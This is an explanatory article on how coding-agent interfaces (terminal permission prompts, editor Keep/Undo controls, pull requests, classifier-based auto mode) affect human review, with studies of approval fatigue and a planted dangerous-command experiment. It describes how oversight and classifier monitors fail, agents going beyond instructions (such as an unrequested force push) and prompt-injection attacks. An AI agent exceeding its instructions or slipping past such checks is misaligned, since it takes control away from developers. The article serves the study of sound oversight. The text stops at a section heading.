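# How coding agent interfaces affect the quality of human review

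## What is a person asked to approve when an agent writes code?

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. The person who gives the agent its task, called the invoker, types a request in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Overview* of Claude Code, for example, suggests asking it to write tests for the login code, run them and fix whatever fails. The agent does the work, and the invoker has to decide whether to accept it.

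Software teams were approving code changes long before agents existed. In code review, a second programmer looks over a change before it reaches users. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists aims well beyond finding defects, including passing on knowledge and keeping a team aware of what is changing. With a coding agent, the product and its settings determine what the reviewer sees and when. The reviewer may be asked to approve a single command, a highlighted edit in a file, or a finished set of changes the next morning, and approval means something different in each case.

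### From an edit to running software

A program is a collection of text files, sometimes many thousands of them, which programmers keep in a repository along with their earlier versions. Changing the program means changing lines in those files, and a diff shows which lines were added and removed between two versions. According to Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, the company's editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), shows removals in red and additions in green.

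Most teams do not edit the main version of their code directly. They work on a parallel copy, called a branch, and then open a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Merging brings the changes into the main version, which then goes out to users. GitHub hosts code for a large share of the world's projects, and its *Pull requests* page describes separate tabs for the description and discussion, the diff ("Files changed") and automated checks.

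Most of those checks are automated tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks whether the result is what the test's author expected. For example, a test might submit a wrong password and confirm that the login fails. Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include.

Branch protection is a set of repository rules that block a merge until conditions are met, typically a number of approving reviews and passing tests. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the rules do not apply to a repository's administrators by default.

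An invented example will help from here on. A developer asks an agent to add a password-reset link to a website. The agent changes 240 lines in six files, and nearly all of them do what the request implied: a new page, an email template, code that issues one-time links, some tests. The last file holds settings, and its diff contains this:

```diff
- session_length = "30 minutes"
+ session_length = "30 days"
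```

Nobody requested the line of code that now leaves an account open for a month when a person logs in on a shared computer and walks away. But the line is valid, all the tests pass, and the reset link works.

### What a yes can cover

The developer in this example could approve at least five different things, only two of which would normally contain the offending line.

A person may be asked to approve the agent's plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the person accepts. When accepting, the person also chooses how closely to supervise the work that follows. One option lets the agent start without routine questions, and another has it ask about every edit. A plan for the reset link would mention the page, the email and the one-time links, but it would mention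 the session length only if the agent already intended to change it. Still, some developers check the plan instead of the code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, and several did this, treating the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent went on to do.

A permission prompt covers a single action, such as running the tests, installing a package or deleting a folder. The person approving it is judging what that action may do to the machine and the data on it. They could answer every such prompt correctly and still not know whether the new code is any good.

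Approving an edit means accepting a change to a file or to one spot in it. Approving a pull request means accepting all the edits together, usually with a description and test results alongside. Only these two contain the session line.

The fifth possibility is to approve only a working result. The person opens the page, clicks the link, receives the email, and approves. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues was content to let the agent "run wild" on demos. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, a team could treat the code as a "black box". In the example, someone trying out the feature would discover the problem only if they stayed logged in for more than half an hour and then noticed that the site had failed to log them out.

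### Three families of interface

A terminal agent runs from a command line, a text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. The person sees a running log of the agent's actions and occasional requests for approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the person must approve most file edits, commands and network connections before they happen, so the session line would appear in its own edit, probably after the person had already approved the other five files. Another mode accepts edits inside the project folder automatically but still requires approval for most commands. Anthropic recommends it to people who would rather look at the diff afterwards.

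Most sessions no longer start in manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode, and later versions extended that default to every plan. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions in place of the person and blocks those it rates as dangerous. It doesn't check ordinary file edits inside the project folder, so the agent adds the 30-day line without asking anyone. The line may scroll past in the log, and it stays in the diff for anyone who opens it later. A later commit or push would go through the classifier, but the default rules Anthropic publishes for that step cover things like leaked secrets, not longer login sessions.

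Codex has a similar default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it edits files and runs commands within the project folder on its own, and asks before editing outside that folder or using the network. So the log is often all a person can look at while a terminal agent works. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched it, perhaps because they were mostly handing over small tasks.

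An editor agent works inside a code editor (IDE), which marks the agent's changes in the files. For Copilot's edits, VS Code puts Keep and Undo controls beside each change and has other controls to keep or undo all the changes in one file or in every file. The session line would be highlighted in the sixth file with its own Keep and Undo controls, but the person would see it only if they reached that file before keeping all the changes.

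However, the agent's pending edits are already on disk before anyone reviews them or chooses Keep, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*. If the developer starts the website to try the reset link, it will already run with 30-day sessions. (Microsoft's older lesson for beginners says instead that nothing is saved until they accept it.) The list of pending edits also omits changes that the agent makes by running a terminal command, because it tracks only those made with supported editing tools. If the agent had changed the settings file that way, the developer would have to find the file in the editor's separate source-control view.

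Editors can require approval earlier than this. VS Code has a setting that makes the agent show a diff and wait for approval before it saves changes to files the user has marked as sensitive. A user who had thought to mark the session settings as sensitive would have to approve any change to them before it was saved.

A background agent works unattended, usually on a remote machine, and delivers a finished change. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a temporary environment in which the agent can explore the code, edit it and run tests for up to 59 minutes. The agent puts its changes on a branch and opens a pull request, either straight away or when the person asks for one. The person who started the agent can read the logs but need not watch it work, and may well first see the code in the pull request. There, the session line appears in the last of six changed files, below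 about 200 lines of reasonable code, and one approval covers all six files.

GitHub presents its cloud agent as more transparent than an editor session because the agent records each step in a commit and a log, while decisions made in an editor are lost unless someone commits them. The agent does seem to leave a better record, but in exchange, a person watches less of the work as it happens.

None of these families corresponds neatly to a product. Anthropic says Claude Code runs the same engine in the terminal, in editors and in cloud sessions, and OpenAI offers Codex as a terminal program, an editor extension and a cloud service. A single editor can also mix the families. In VS Code's main window, Copilot's edits come with Keep and Undo controls, Claude's and Codex's edits come as diffs of files already saved, and a cloud session ends in a pull request. Someone who compares users of two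 products may therefore learn very little about interfaces unless they know which mode each person was using.

### How to tell a good review from a bad one

The simplest measure is how much of the change the reviewer read. For the 240-line change, that could be all the lines, the first two files, or only the description. In the survey that Newman and colleagues ran in the summer of 2026 at a large software company, 35% of developers said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 47% said they encountered oversized changes that often. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, a 2026 study of practitioners' discussions, cites earlier research in which the size of a change, its spread across files and its presentation all affected how many defects reviewers found.

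The number of defects caught is a separate measure. A person who opened only the settings file would have read a tiny part of the password-reset change and still caught its one serious problem. Defects caught are also harder to measure, because a count means little without knowing how many defects there were to find, so researchers often plant them. Reviewers' comments are a poor substitute for this count, because *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a Microsoft finding that only 15% of them pointed to a possible defect.

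Understanding is how well the reviewer could explain the result and predict what it will do. A reviewer can read all the code and still lack it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about shipping a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month before. The developer had read every line, and the lines "looked legit", but it is unclear how much someone so new to Go could notice. Reviewers can often comment on naming or layout from the diff alone, as *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* observes, but they need to understand the whole change to find a fault in how the program behaves.

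The last measure is independence, meaning whether the reviewer is someone other than the author. When an agent writes the code, it is not obvious who the author is. For Copilot, GitHub treats the invoker, the person who requested the pull request, much like an author. Where branch protection requires approvals, the invoker can approve the pull request, but that approval does not count toward the requirement, so somebody else has to review it. In the password-reset example, a second reader would not know what the invoker had told the agent to do. That could help, because nothing would incline them to skim. It could also hurt, because they may assume that someone wanted longer sessions.

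An approval rate, the share of requests that people approve, measures none of this. It is presumably reported so often because it is easy to collect. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, and says that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 3 in every 100 commands are harmful, a careful reader who refuses exactly those three has the same 97% approval rate as a bored reader who refuses three at random, though the bored reader approves about 2.9 of the three harmful commands on average.

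Pull request approvals can also be hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a rising approval rate among people who repeatedly review agents' code, which could mean that the reviewers became less careful or that the code got better. The record of a single approval can also omit who did what. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial-technology startup, quotes one engineer's account of an approval in which an agent read the code, a person checked what the agent found, and a person then made the decision, but the platform recorded only the approval.

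People who worry about high approval rates are usually thinking of habituation, a weakening response to a request or signal that someone has met many times. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls one form of it "approval fatigue". In the password-reset example, habituation would do harm at the sixth edit prompt, which comes after five harmless ones. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, in place of one's own checking. A developer might take the passing tests and the lack of any warning as a sign that the settings file was fine, though no test in the example checks session length. Either tendency could produce a 97% approval rate, but so could a long run of commands that were right to approve. Telling these explanations apart requires a request that is known to be wrong to approve.

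## Do people read the permission prompts in a terminal?

People often don't read them, although the strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells an alternative. In August 2026 it published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, and 910 of them approved it. Anthropic used the result to argue that a classifier should review commands instead. How well the result applies to human review in general depends on what the prompts contain and how many commands never trigger one.

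### From a command to a question

Suppose the developer in the password-reset example is using Claude Code's Manual mode, and the agent's next step is to run the tests. The AI model can't run anything itself. It requests `npm test`, a common command for running a project's tests, and the Claude Code program on the developer's computer handles the request. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program first checks the developer's saved rules that deny commands, then those that require a prompt, then those that allow commands. The first matching rule applies, so a broad ban overrides a narrower permission. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder or searching for text, run without a prompt unless a rule blocks them or requires one. Most other commands produce a prompt.

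The developer sees a short prompt with the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a language for typing commands to a computer), the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" They can approve once, approve and turn off future questions about commands beginning with `npm test`, approve and move the whole session into auto mode, or refuse. If they add a comment to a refusal, the agent receives it as the reason and continues working. A refusal without a comment normally stops the agent, so refusing tends to make more work for the developer than approving.

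The agent writes the description that a person reads in the permission prompt before reading the command. Anthropic removes such descriptions, along with the rest of the agent's prose, before its classifier examines a command, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

Reading the command may not help much either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever that file contains. User review contributed to 105 of the study's 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports evidently fall under both). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about agent products generally: diffs and plans give the approver the most information, but most prompts people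 receive show a raw command on one line.

In the password-reset example, a developer who read every command prompt carefully might see the tests, the installation of an email library and the creation of a database table, and would be right to approve all three. The session line would appear in a file-edit prompt rather than a command prompt. If the agent instead changed the setting with a one-line text-replacement command, the prompt would contain the words "30 days", and the developer might well spot them, but if it ran a setup script that made the same change, the prompt would contain only the script's name.

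### How prompts disappear

Choosing "don't ask again" for a command saves a rule in the project's settings that applies to every later session in that repository. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends, but a developer who gets impatient at the third edit and allows the rest still won't see a prompt for the sixth.

Users can also write rules by hand, and a small difference in wording can greatly change what a rule permits. For Git, the usual program for storing versions of code, `git log *` permits looking at a project's history, while `git *` permits every Git command, including those that discard work. A rule for `python:*` permits any Python program, which in practice means almost any action. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one rule allowing commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command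 and another 43% had rules about as broad as the Python one, though it's unclear whether those percentages are of all users or only those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

So the 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that developers still see. A developer who has turned off the prompt for `npm test` no longer approves it hundreds of times, and a developer in bypass mode sees almost no prompts. The approval rate had risen to 97% by August from the 93% given in Anthropic's earlier article on building auto mode, although the remaining prompts might be expected to be more unusual and so refused more often. More competent agents could explain the rise, but so could developers approving more prompts without reading them.

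Auto mode removes most of the remaining prompts. It first applies the saved rules, except those broad enough to let arbitrary code skip the check. It then allows reads and ordinary edits inside the project. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the output of earlier commands, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. In the version Anthropic described, the classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. A second stage reasons longer about any action the first one flagged.

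When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another approach. The person starts getting prompts again only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's documentation. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, that people go nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

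Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also uses a classifier. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the classifier is now the default for new users and interrupts the person at least once in about 7% of chats. It can open files before deciding, so when an agent asks to run `python script.py`, the classifier can read the script. A person at a one-line prompt would have to go and find the script, which suggests that part of a classifier's advantage is better information.

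### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that reading everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

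Most respondents said they are selective about which prompts they read closely. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. That would be sensible, provided a skim is enough to identify the requests that need a closer look.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to bring the same care to permission prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as using the internet or reading files that contain secrets. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without a close look. Among the rest it was 67%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who inspected diffs were, however, less likely to approve several of the riskier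 types without a close look. Of the developers who were aware of a security incident or a concerning practice, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more prompts.

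More than a decade ago, researchers asked the same question about smartphones. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues examined whether people noticed and understood the list of permissions shown when they installed an app. Salerno and colleagues summarize studies of this kind as finding limited attention and comprehension. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) describes a field study in which 36 people used modified phones that logged what their apps accessed for a week. Participants wanted to block about a third of the requests. The study recommended asking about some permissions at the moment of use instead of all at once during installation. Terminal agents ask at the moment of use, but they may do so dozens or hundreds of times a day, and the Android researchers were already worried about habituation when an installation involved four permissions on average.

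### One dangerous command

The survey answers are all self-reports. The experiment with 1,053 testers recorded what people did when a command was wrong to approve.

A research vendor hired the testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the answer. (Approving it ran nothing dangerous, because only the text had changed.)

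The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
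| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company stopped every command that either the classifier or the tester rejected, adding the testers would raise the number stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through, where a second check is most useful. They caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, and would have caught about 16 if the two sets of decisions had been unrelated. Presumably most of those 116 commands looked more innocent than the rest.

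Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This could be habituation, but each tester received only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. People who click quickly may also reach a fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read. Unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared, some of the fall could reflect who got that far.

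Fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation. Five in six testers approved the dangerous command even near the start, and if all the testers had done as well as the early ones, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in their own work, or not understood the command, or not cared.

### Would people do better on their own projects?

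It would have been fairly reasonable for the testers not to care, since they had no code of their own to lose. Someone who read and recognized the command but approved it because a test machine didn't matter counts as a failure in these results. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. So 13.6% is the rate of refusal, and probably underestimates how many testers read the command. However, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

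The setting also took away an advantage people have over any classifier, which is that they know what they meant. In a test described in Anthropic's earlier article, the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a pull request does not authorize a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, and the developer who typed the request would know that. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so people working on their own projects do block some actions. In the same article, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action.

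Another gap is that the experiment counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. An earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, but there is no matching figure for the testers. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, they were over four times as likely to refuse a dangerous prompt as a harmless one, so at least some of them were reading the prompts.

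Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both kinds of mistake, though with people who don't work in software. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of those seven, far from the 13.6% figure, and let through 94% of the actions the task required.

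There are plenty of possible reasons for the difference. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. There were only 18 of them, more than a third were wrong to approve, and the participants had just answered questions about permissions. It does suggest that people can sort good requests from bad ones when the requests are few and the consequences are visible. (Rules set in advance didn't help. Participants who wrote four standing rules mostly chose "ask", then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.)

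Anthropic offers a second comparison, from real use. Its safety systems had flagged some sessions in May and June 2026, and a model graded the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People had their own projects at stake, but they weren't randomly assigned to a mode. The rates also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, for example, auto mode would have a slightly higher rate of harmful sessions overall.

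The narrow conclusion about dangerous commands still seems sound. If people were three times as good on their own projects as in the experiment, they would stop about 41% of obviously dangerous commands, which is still less than half the classifier's rate. But the result can't be assumed to apply to code, because nobody in the experiment reviewed a planted diff, and the line that keeps users logged in for 30 days is not a dangerous command. The classifier doesn't check such edits at all. Manual mode users at least get a prompt that shows the line, though the experiment doesn't show how often they would read it.

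The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't produce safe behavior. He pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation. He worried more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In a test Anthropic had commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. But without auto mode, attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

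Willison's counterexample is a software package whose instructions say to use a second package to fetch model files before running the tests. The second package secretly steals data. A person would find it hard to refuse that command at a prompt, because it looks like a normal part of the setup. Willison would rather limit what an agent can access, so that less depends on anyone's judgment of a command.

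### Why do people reject plans so much more often?

People reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, which may well be true. Plans are written in ordinary language and arrive soon after the request, while the person still has it in mind. There are also far fewer plans than commands.

However, rejecting a plan differs from rejecting a single command. A person rejects a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which lets them say what to change and get another version, so it is closer to editing a draft than to refusing a request. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach, and someone who refuses `npm test` usually has no broader approach to reject.

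Plans probably also deserve to be rejected more often. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A person could notice most of the more common problems by reading a plan. Users who choose to plan first may also be pickier than average.

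So a careful reader could produce both rates. To find out whether people read plans more closely than commands, someone would have to plant a bad step in a plan, as the vendor did with the command.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Approving each step may be the wrong thing to measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed Claude Code use before auto mode, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving every action and instead watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

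That is possible, but the change is modest. Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns alone, and The Decoder, a technology news site, used the heading that they "don't intervene much more often". Some of the rise may be mechanical, because people who have turned the prompts off can no longer object there and have to interrupt instead. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input.

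The reasons for interrupting don't especially suggest that people were watching for danger either. In the largest group of interruptions (32%), people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in the next largest (17%), they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed, but the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 rarely watched the log. We can't tell from an interruption rate which is more typical, because someone who watches closely and sees nothing wrong leaves the same record as someone who isn't watching.

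Some developers reserve permission prompts for work that worries them. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he normally uses auto mode but leaves it when a session touches systems customers depend on, and then checks each action by hand. He has fewer prompts to read and more to lose, so his situation is probably close to the best case for a permission prompt, and the 1,053 testers worked in far less favorable conditions. Even then, he switches to the mode that accepts file edits automatically, so he would get no prompt for the session line.

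An interruption may come too late to prevent harm. A developer who happens to see "30 days" scroll past can stop the agent and change the line back with no harm done, but if the line shows the agent deleting a customer database, the data may already be gone.

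## How closely do people check edits inside a code editor?

There is no good direct measurement yet of how closely people check edits inside a code editor. Researchers have collected thousands of editor sessions, but they recorded what developers typed to the agent, not what they read. An editor gives people more to inspect than a permission prompt does, and product documentation describes fairly clearly what they can see there. The documentation also shows that accepting an edit often changes only a mark on the screen.

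### What a click on Keep does

Suppose the developer in the password-reset example uses Copilot in VS Code. When the agent finishes, the chat panel lists six changed files. The developer opens one, reads a highlighted change and clicks Keep. The agent's edits are already on disk, so clicking Keep doesn't change the program. According to Microsoft's documentation, Keep retains the change and clears its pending-review mark. It doesn't commit the change (save it as a step in the project's history) or stage it (select it for the next commit). Undo changes the file by restoring the old lines.

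A developer who clicks Keep on the 30-day session line ends up with the same website as one who never opens the settings file. In a forum thread called *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, a user of Antigravity, Google's code editor, said they couldn't see how accepting edits differed from ignoring them, since the edits were already in the files and would go into the next commit either way. In VS Code, the main difference is that the editor records which edits the person has dealt with.

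Even that record is unreliable, because developers can keep edits without reading them. By default, VS Code jumps to the next pending change after each decision, which should help developers who intend to review every change. But a developer who reads two files and then keeps everything also marks the session line as dealt with. Staging changes in the source-control view automatically keeps the matching edits, so a developer can keep the edits in all six files without opening any of them. An older kind of session, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, can keep edits on a timer unless the developer hovers over the controls.

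According to Cursor's 2025 documentation, the editor shows a colored diff when the agent finishes, and a bar at the bottom of the screen lets the person accept or reject the current file and move to the next. To accept most of a change, Cursor advises rejecting the unwanted lines and then clicking "Accept all". This is quick, but the lines a person accepts this way can include lines they never saw. In a feature request titled *"Approve All Files" needs confirmation + undo*, one user complained that the button takes effect immediately and that there is no way to undo it in bulk.

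Cursor also has an Agents Window for managing agents across projects. According to a reply on the company's forum, in *When using 'Agents Window', should Approve/Undo diffs be visible and actionable*, people stage or revert whole files there and have to use the ordinary editor window to approve single changes. Another user, in *Diff-iculty seeing what's changing*, missed seeing what had changed after each message, because the new window showed only Git-based diffs. If the developer reads all 240 lines and then asks for one small correction, a comparison with the last commit mixes the correction in with everything they have already read.

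The timing of review can also change. In *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, someone replying to a frustrated user confirmed that the default in Cursor's new window had shifted toward reviewing a whole session. They suggested turning off a setting called Auto-Run, which should make the agent ask before it applies changes instead of writing everything to disk and summarizing it at the end. Two Cursor users may therefore be doing quite different things when they "accept" an edit.

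### What is easy to see, and what is easy to miss

The main advantage of an editor is that it gives reviewers easy access to the rest of the program. A developer puzzled by the session line could search for every use of `session_length`, jump to the code that logs people out, and find that the change affects every user, not just those resetting a password. That would be hard to work out from a two-line diff. Microsoft's *copilot edits*, a page about Copilot in Visual Studio (a separate program from VS Code), describes opening any changed file on its own to see the full context.

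The developer can also run the website with the pending edits before deciding. This is a good way to test whether the reset link works, but it is unlikely to reveal the session line, and a working preview may well convince someone that they have finished checking.

All of these tools help only if the developer opens the settings file or has a reason to search for it. Visual Studio can collapse the changes to just the file headers, and it has a control that accepts all files at once. A developer could presumably use both and accept the session line without ever displaying it.

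Sometimes the editor has failed to show all of an agent's edits. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor's Agent automatic apply changes to my files* acknowledged a bug in version 2.5.24 and later. When an agent changed several files or functions, the editor and its review panel showed only the first diff, and the editor applied the rest silently. A developer could read everything on the screen and still miss most of the changes. The suggested workaround was to run `git diff`, which lists the changes in the project's files, after every agent run.

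VS Code leaves changes made by commands out of its list of pending edits, and undoing edits doesn't reverse what a command did elsewhere. Restoring a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the affected files from before a request, brings back those files and the earlier conversation, but it doesn't reverse completed commands, network requests or deployments. If the agent had created a database table for the reset codes, the developer could undo the edits to all six files and the table would still be there.

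### Copilot compared with a more independent agent

In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues compared Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source agent that people instruct through a chat window on a web page. It edits files and runs commands by itself, and has separate tabs for its changes and an embedded editor. The 20 participants were students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on the same type of task: analyzing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing project, or fixing a bug in one. The researchers drew on test problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone, so that participants would have something to contribute.

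Participants solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. With 20 people, that appears to be 5 and 12 successes. Those who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with OpenHands. The OpenHands average rises to 27.9 minutes when the agent's working time is included, so people saved effort but didn't finish sooner.

The effort figures can't show whether people checked less, because the researchers counted time differently for the two tools. They counted the whole session for Copilot, but for OpenHands they counted only the gaps between the agent stopping and starting again after the person's next message. Those gaps include time spent reading the result and writing a new request, but not time spent reading while the agent was working or checking after its last action. A ten-minute review at the end of a session would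 therefore have added ten minutes to the Copilot figure and nothing to the OpenHands figure.

55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better than OpenHands's. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers didn't test anyone's understanding of the code. Familiarity with Copilot may also have helped. But the comments and messages suggest that some people lost track of what OpenHands had done. One participant said its output "seemed kind of hidden". Another asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file and, if so, why. A third asked which folder the changes were in. Participants always ran the code themselves with Copilot, but they tended to ask OpenHands to run it and explain the changes.

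The study is useful evidence about handing over more of the work, but weaker evidence about editors. Copilot users set up the project and ran the programs by hand, so the tools differed in how much they did as well as in how they displayed it. Three of the study's four authors were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. The researchers judged correctness against the task description, so a password-reset feature that met every stated requirement could have passed with the session line still in it.

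### What developers type to the agent

Session logs cover far more people, working on their own projects. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,579 Cursor and Copilot sessions from 899 developers who published their chat histories along with their code. An AI model sorted the 74,998 messages by purpose. Developers reported a failure in 24% of messages and asked the agent to check code or its results in only 4%. They often described what they saw on the screen ("table doesn't update until I refresh") or pasted an error. When they asked how their own project worked, they mostly asked about its behavior and rarely about particular code.

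Tang and colleagues conclude that developers are relying on the AI to understand and validate code instead of reading it directly. That may be right, but the 4% is the share of messages in which developers asked the AI for a check, so it doesn't measure how often they checked the code themselves. A developer who reads a diff, finds nothing wrong and moves on doesn't type anything. The exported chats also don't consistently record accept and reject clicks.

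The messages do show that people notice visible failures, though the session line is unlikely to produce one.

How closely people check edits also depends on the project. Two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, and the median repository had 15 commits over four active days. Someone building a small personal website might reasonably decide that reading every line isn't worth the time, but a bank's developers using the same editor should decide that it is.

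### Why surviving code is weak evidence of reading

A second large dataset, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), comes mostly from terminal agents and links sessions to the code that developers committed. In the first release, in April 2026, which covered about 6,000 sessions, 44% of agent-written lines survived into the committed code. By September the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions and the figure was 59%.

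The agent itself replaced some of the missing lines before the commit, so Baumann and colleagues calculate a second figure that counts only the lines still present when the agent had finished. Of those, 65% survived. People deleted or left out about 30% of everything the agents wrote, which accounts for most of the loss. But they may have done so because the feature didn't work or because they changed their minds, neither of which requires reading the code.

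In the password-reset example, suppose the agent wrote all 240 changed lines and they are all still there when it finishes. A developer who commits everything unread has a survival rate of 100%. One who reads every line and removes only the session line has a rate of 99.6%. One who deletes the new page's 120 lines because they dislike how it looks, without opening the settings file, has a rate of 50%. The only careful reader has almost the same rate as the developer who read nothing, and the developer with the lowest rate missed the problem.

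Baumann and colleagues found that 65% of the agent's output survived in sessions where it wrote at least 99% of the committed code, compared with 56% where the person and the agent both contributed. They note that the higher figure might mean the code was better targeted or that people checked it less closely. An automated security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. That is consistent with less checking, although the two groups may also have been building different kinds of software.

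The rise from 44% to 59% is also hard to interpret. Between the two releases, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Agents may have improved, people may have become less demanding, or the new users may have been doing different work. Both figures are probably too high, because developers who abandon the agent's work entirely never commit the session log, so the dataset doesn't include those sessions.

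### Do editor users correct agents more often?

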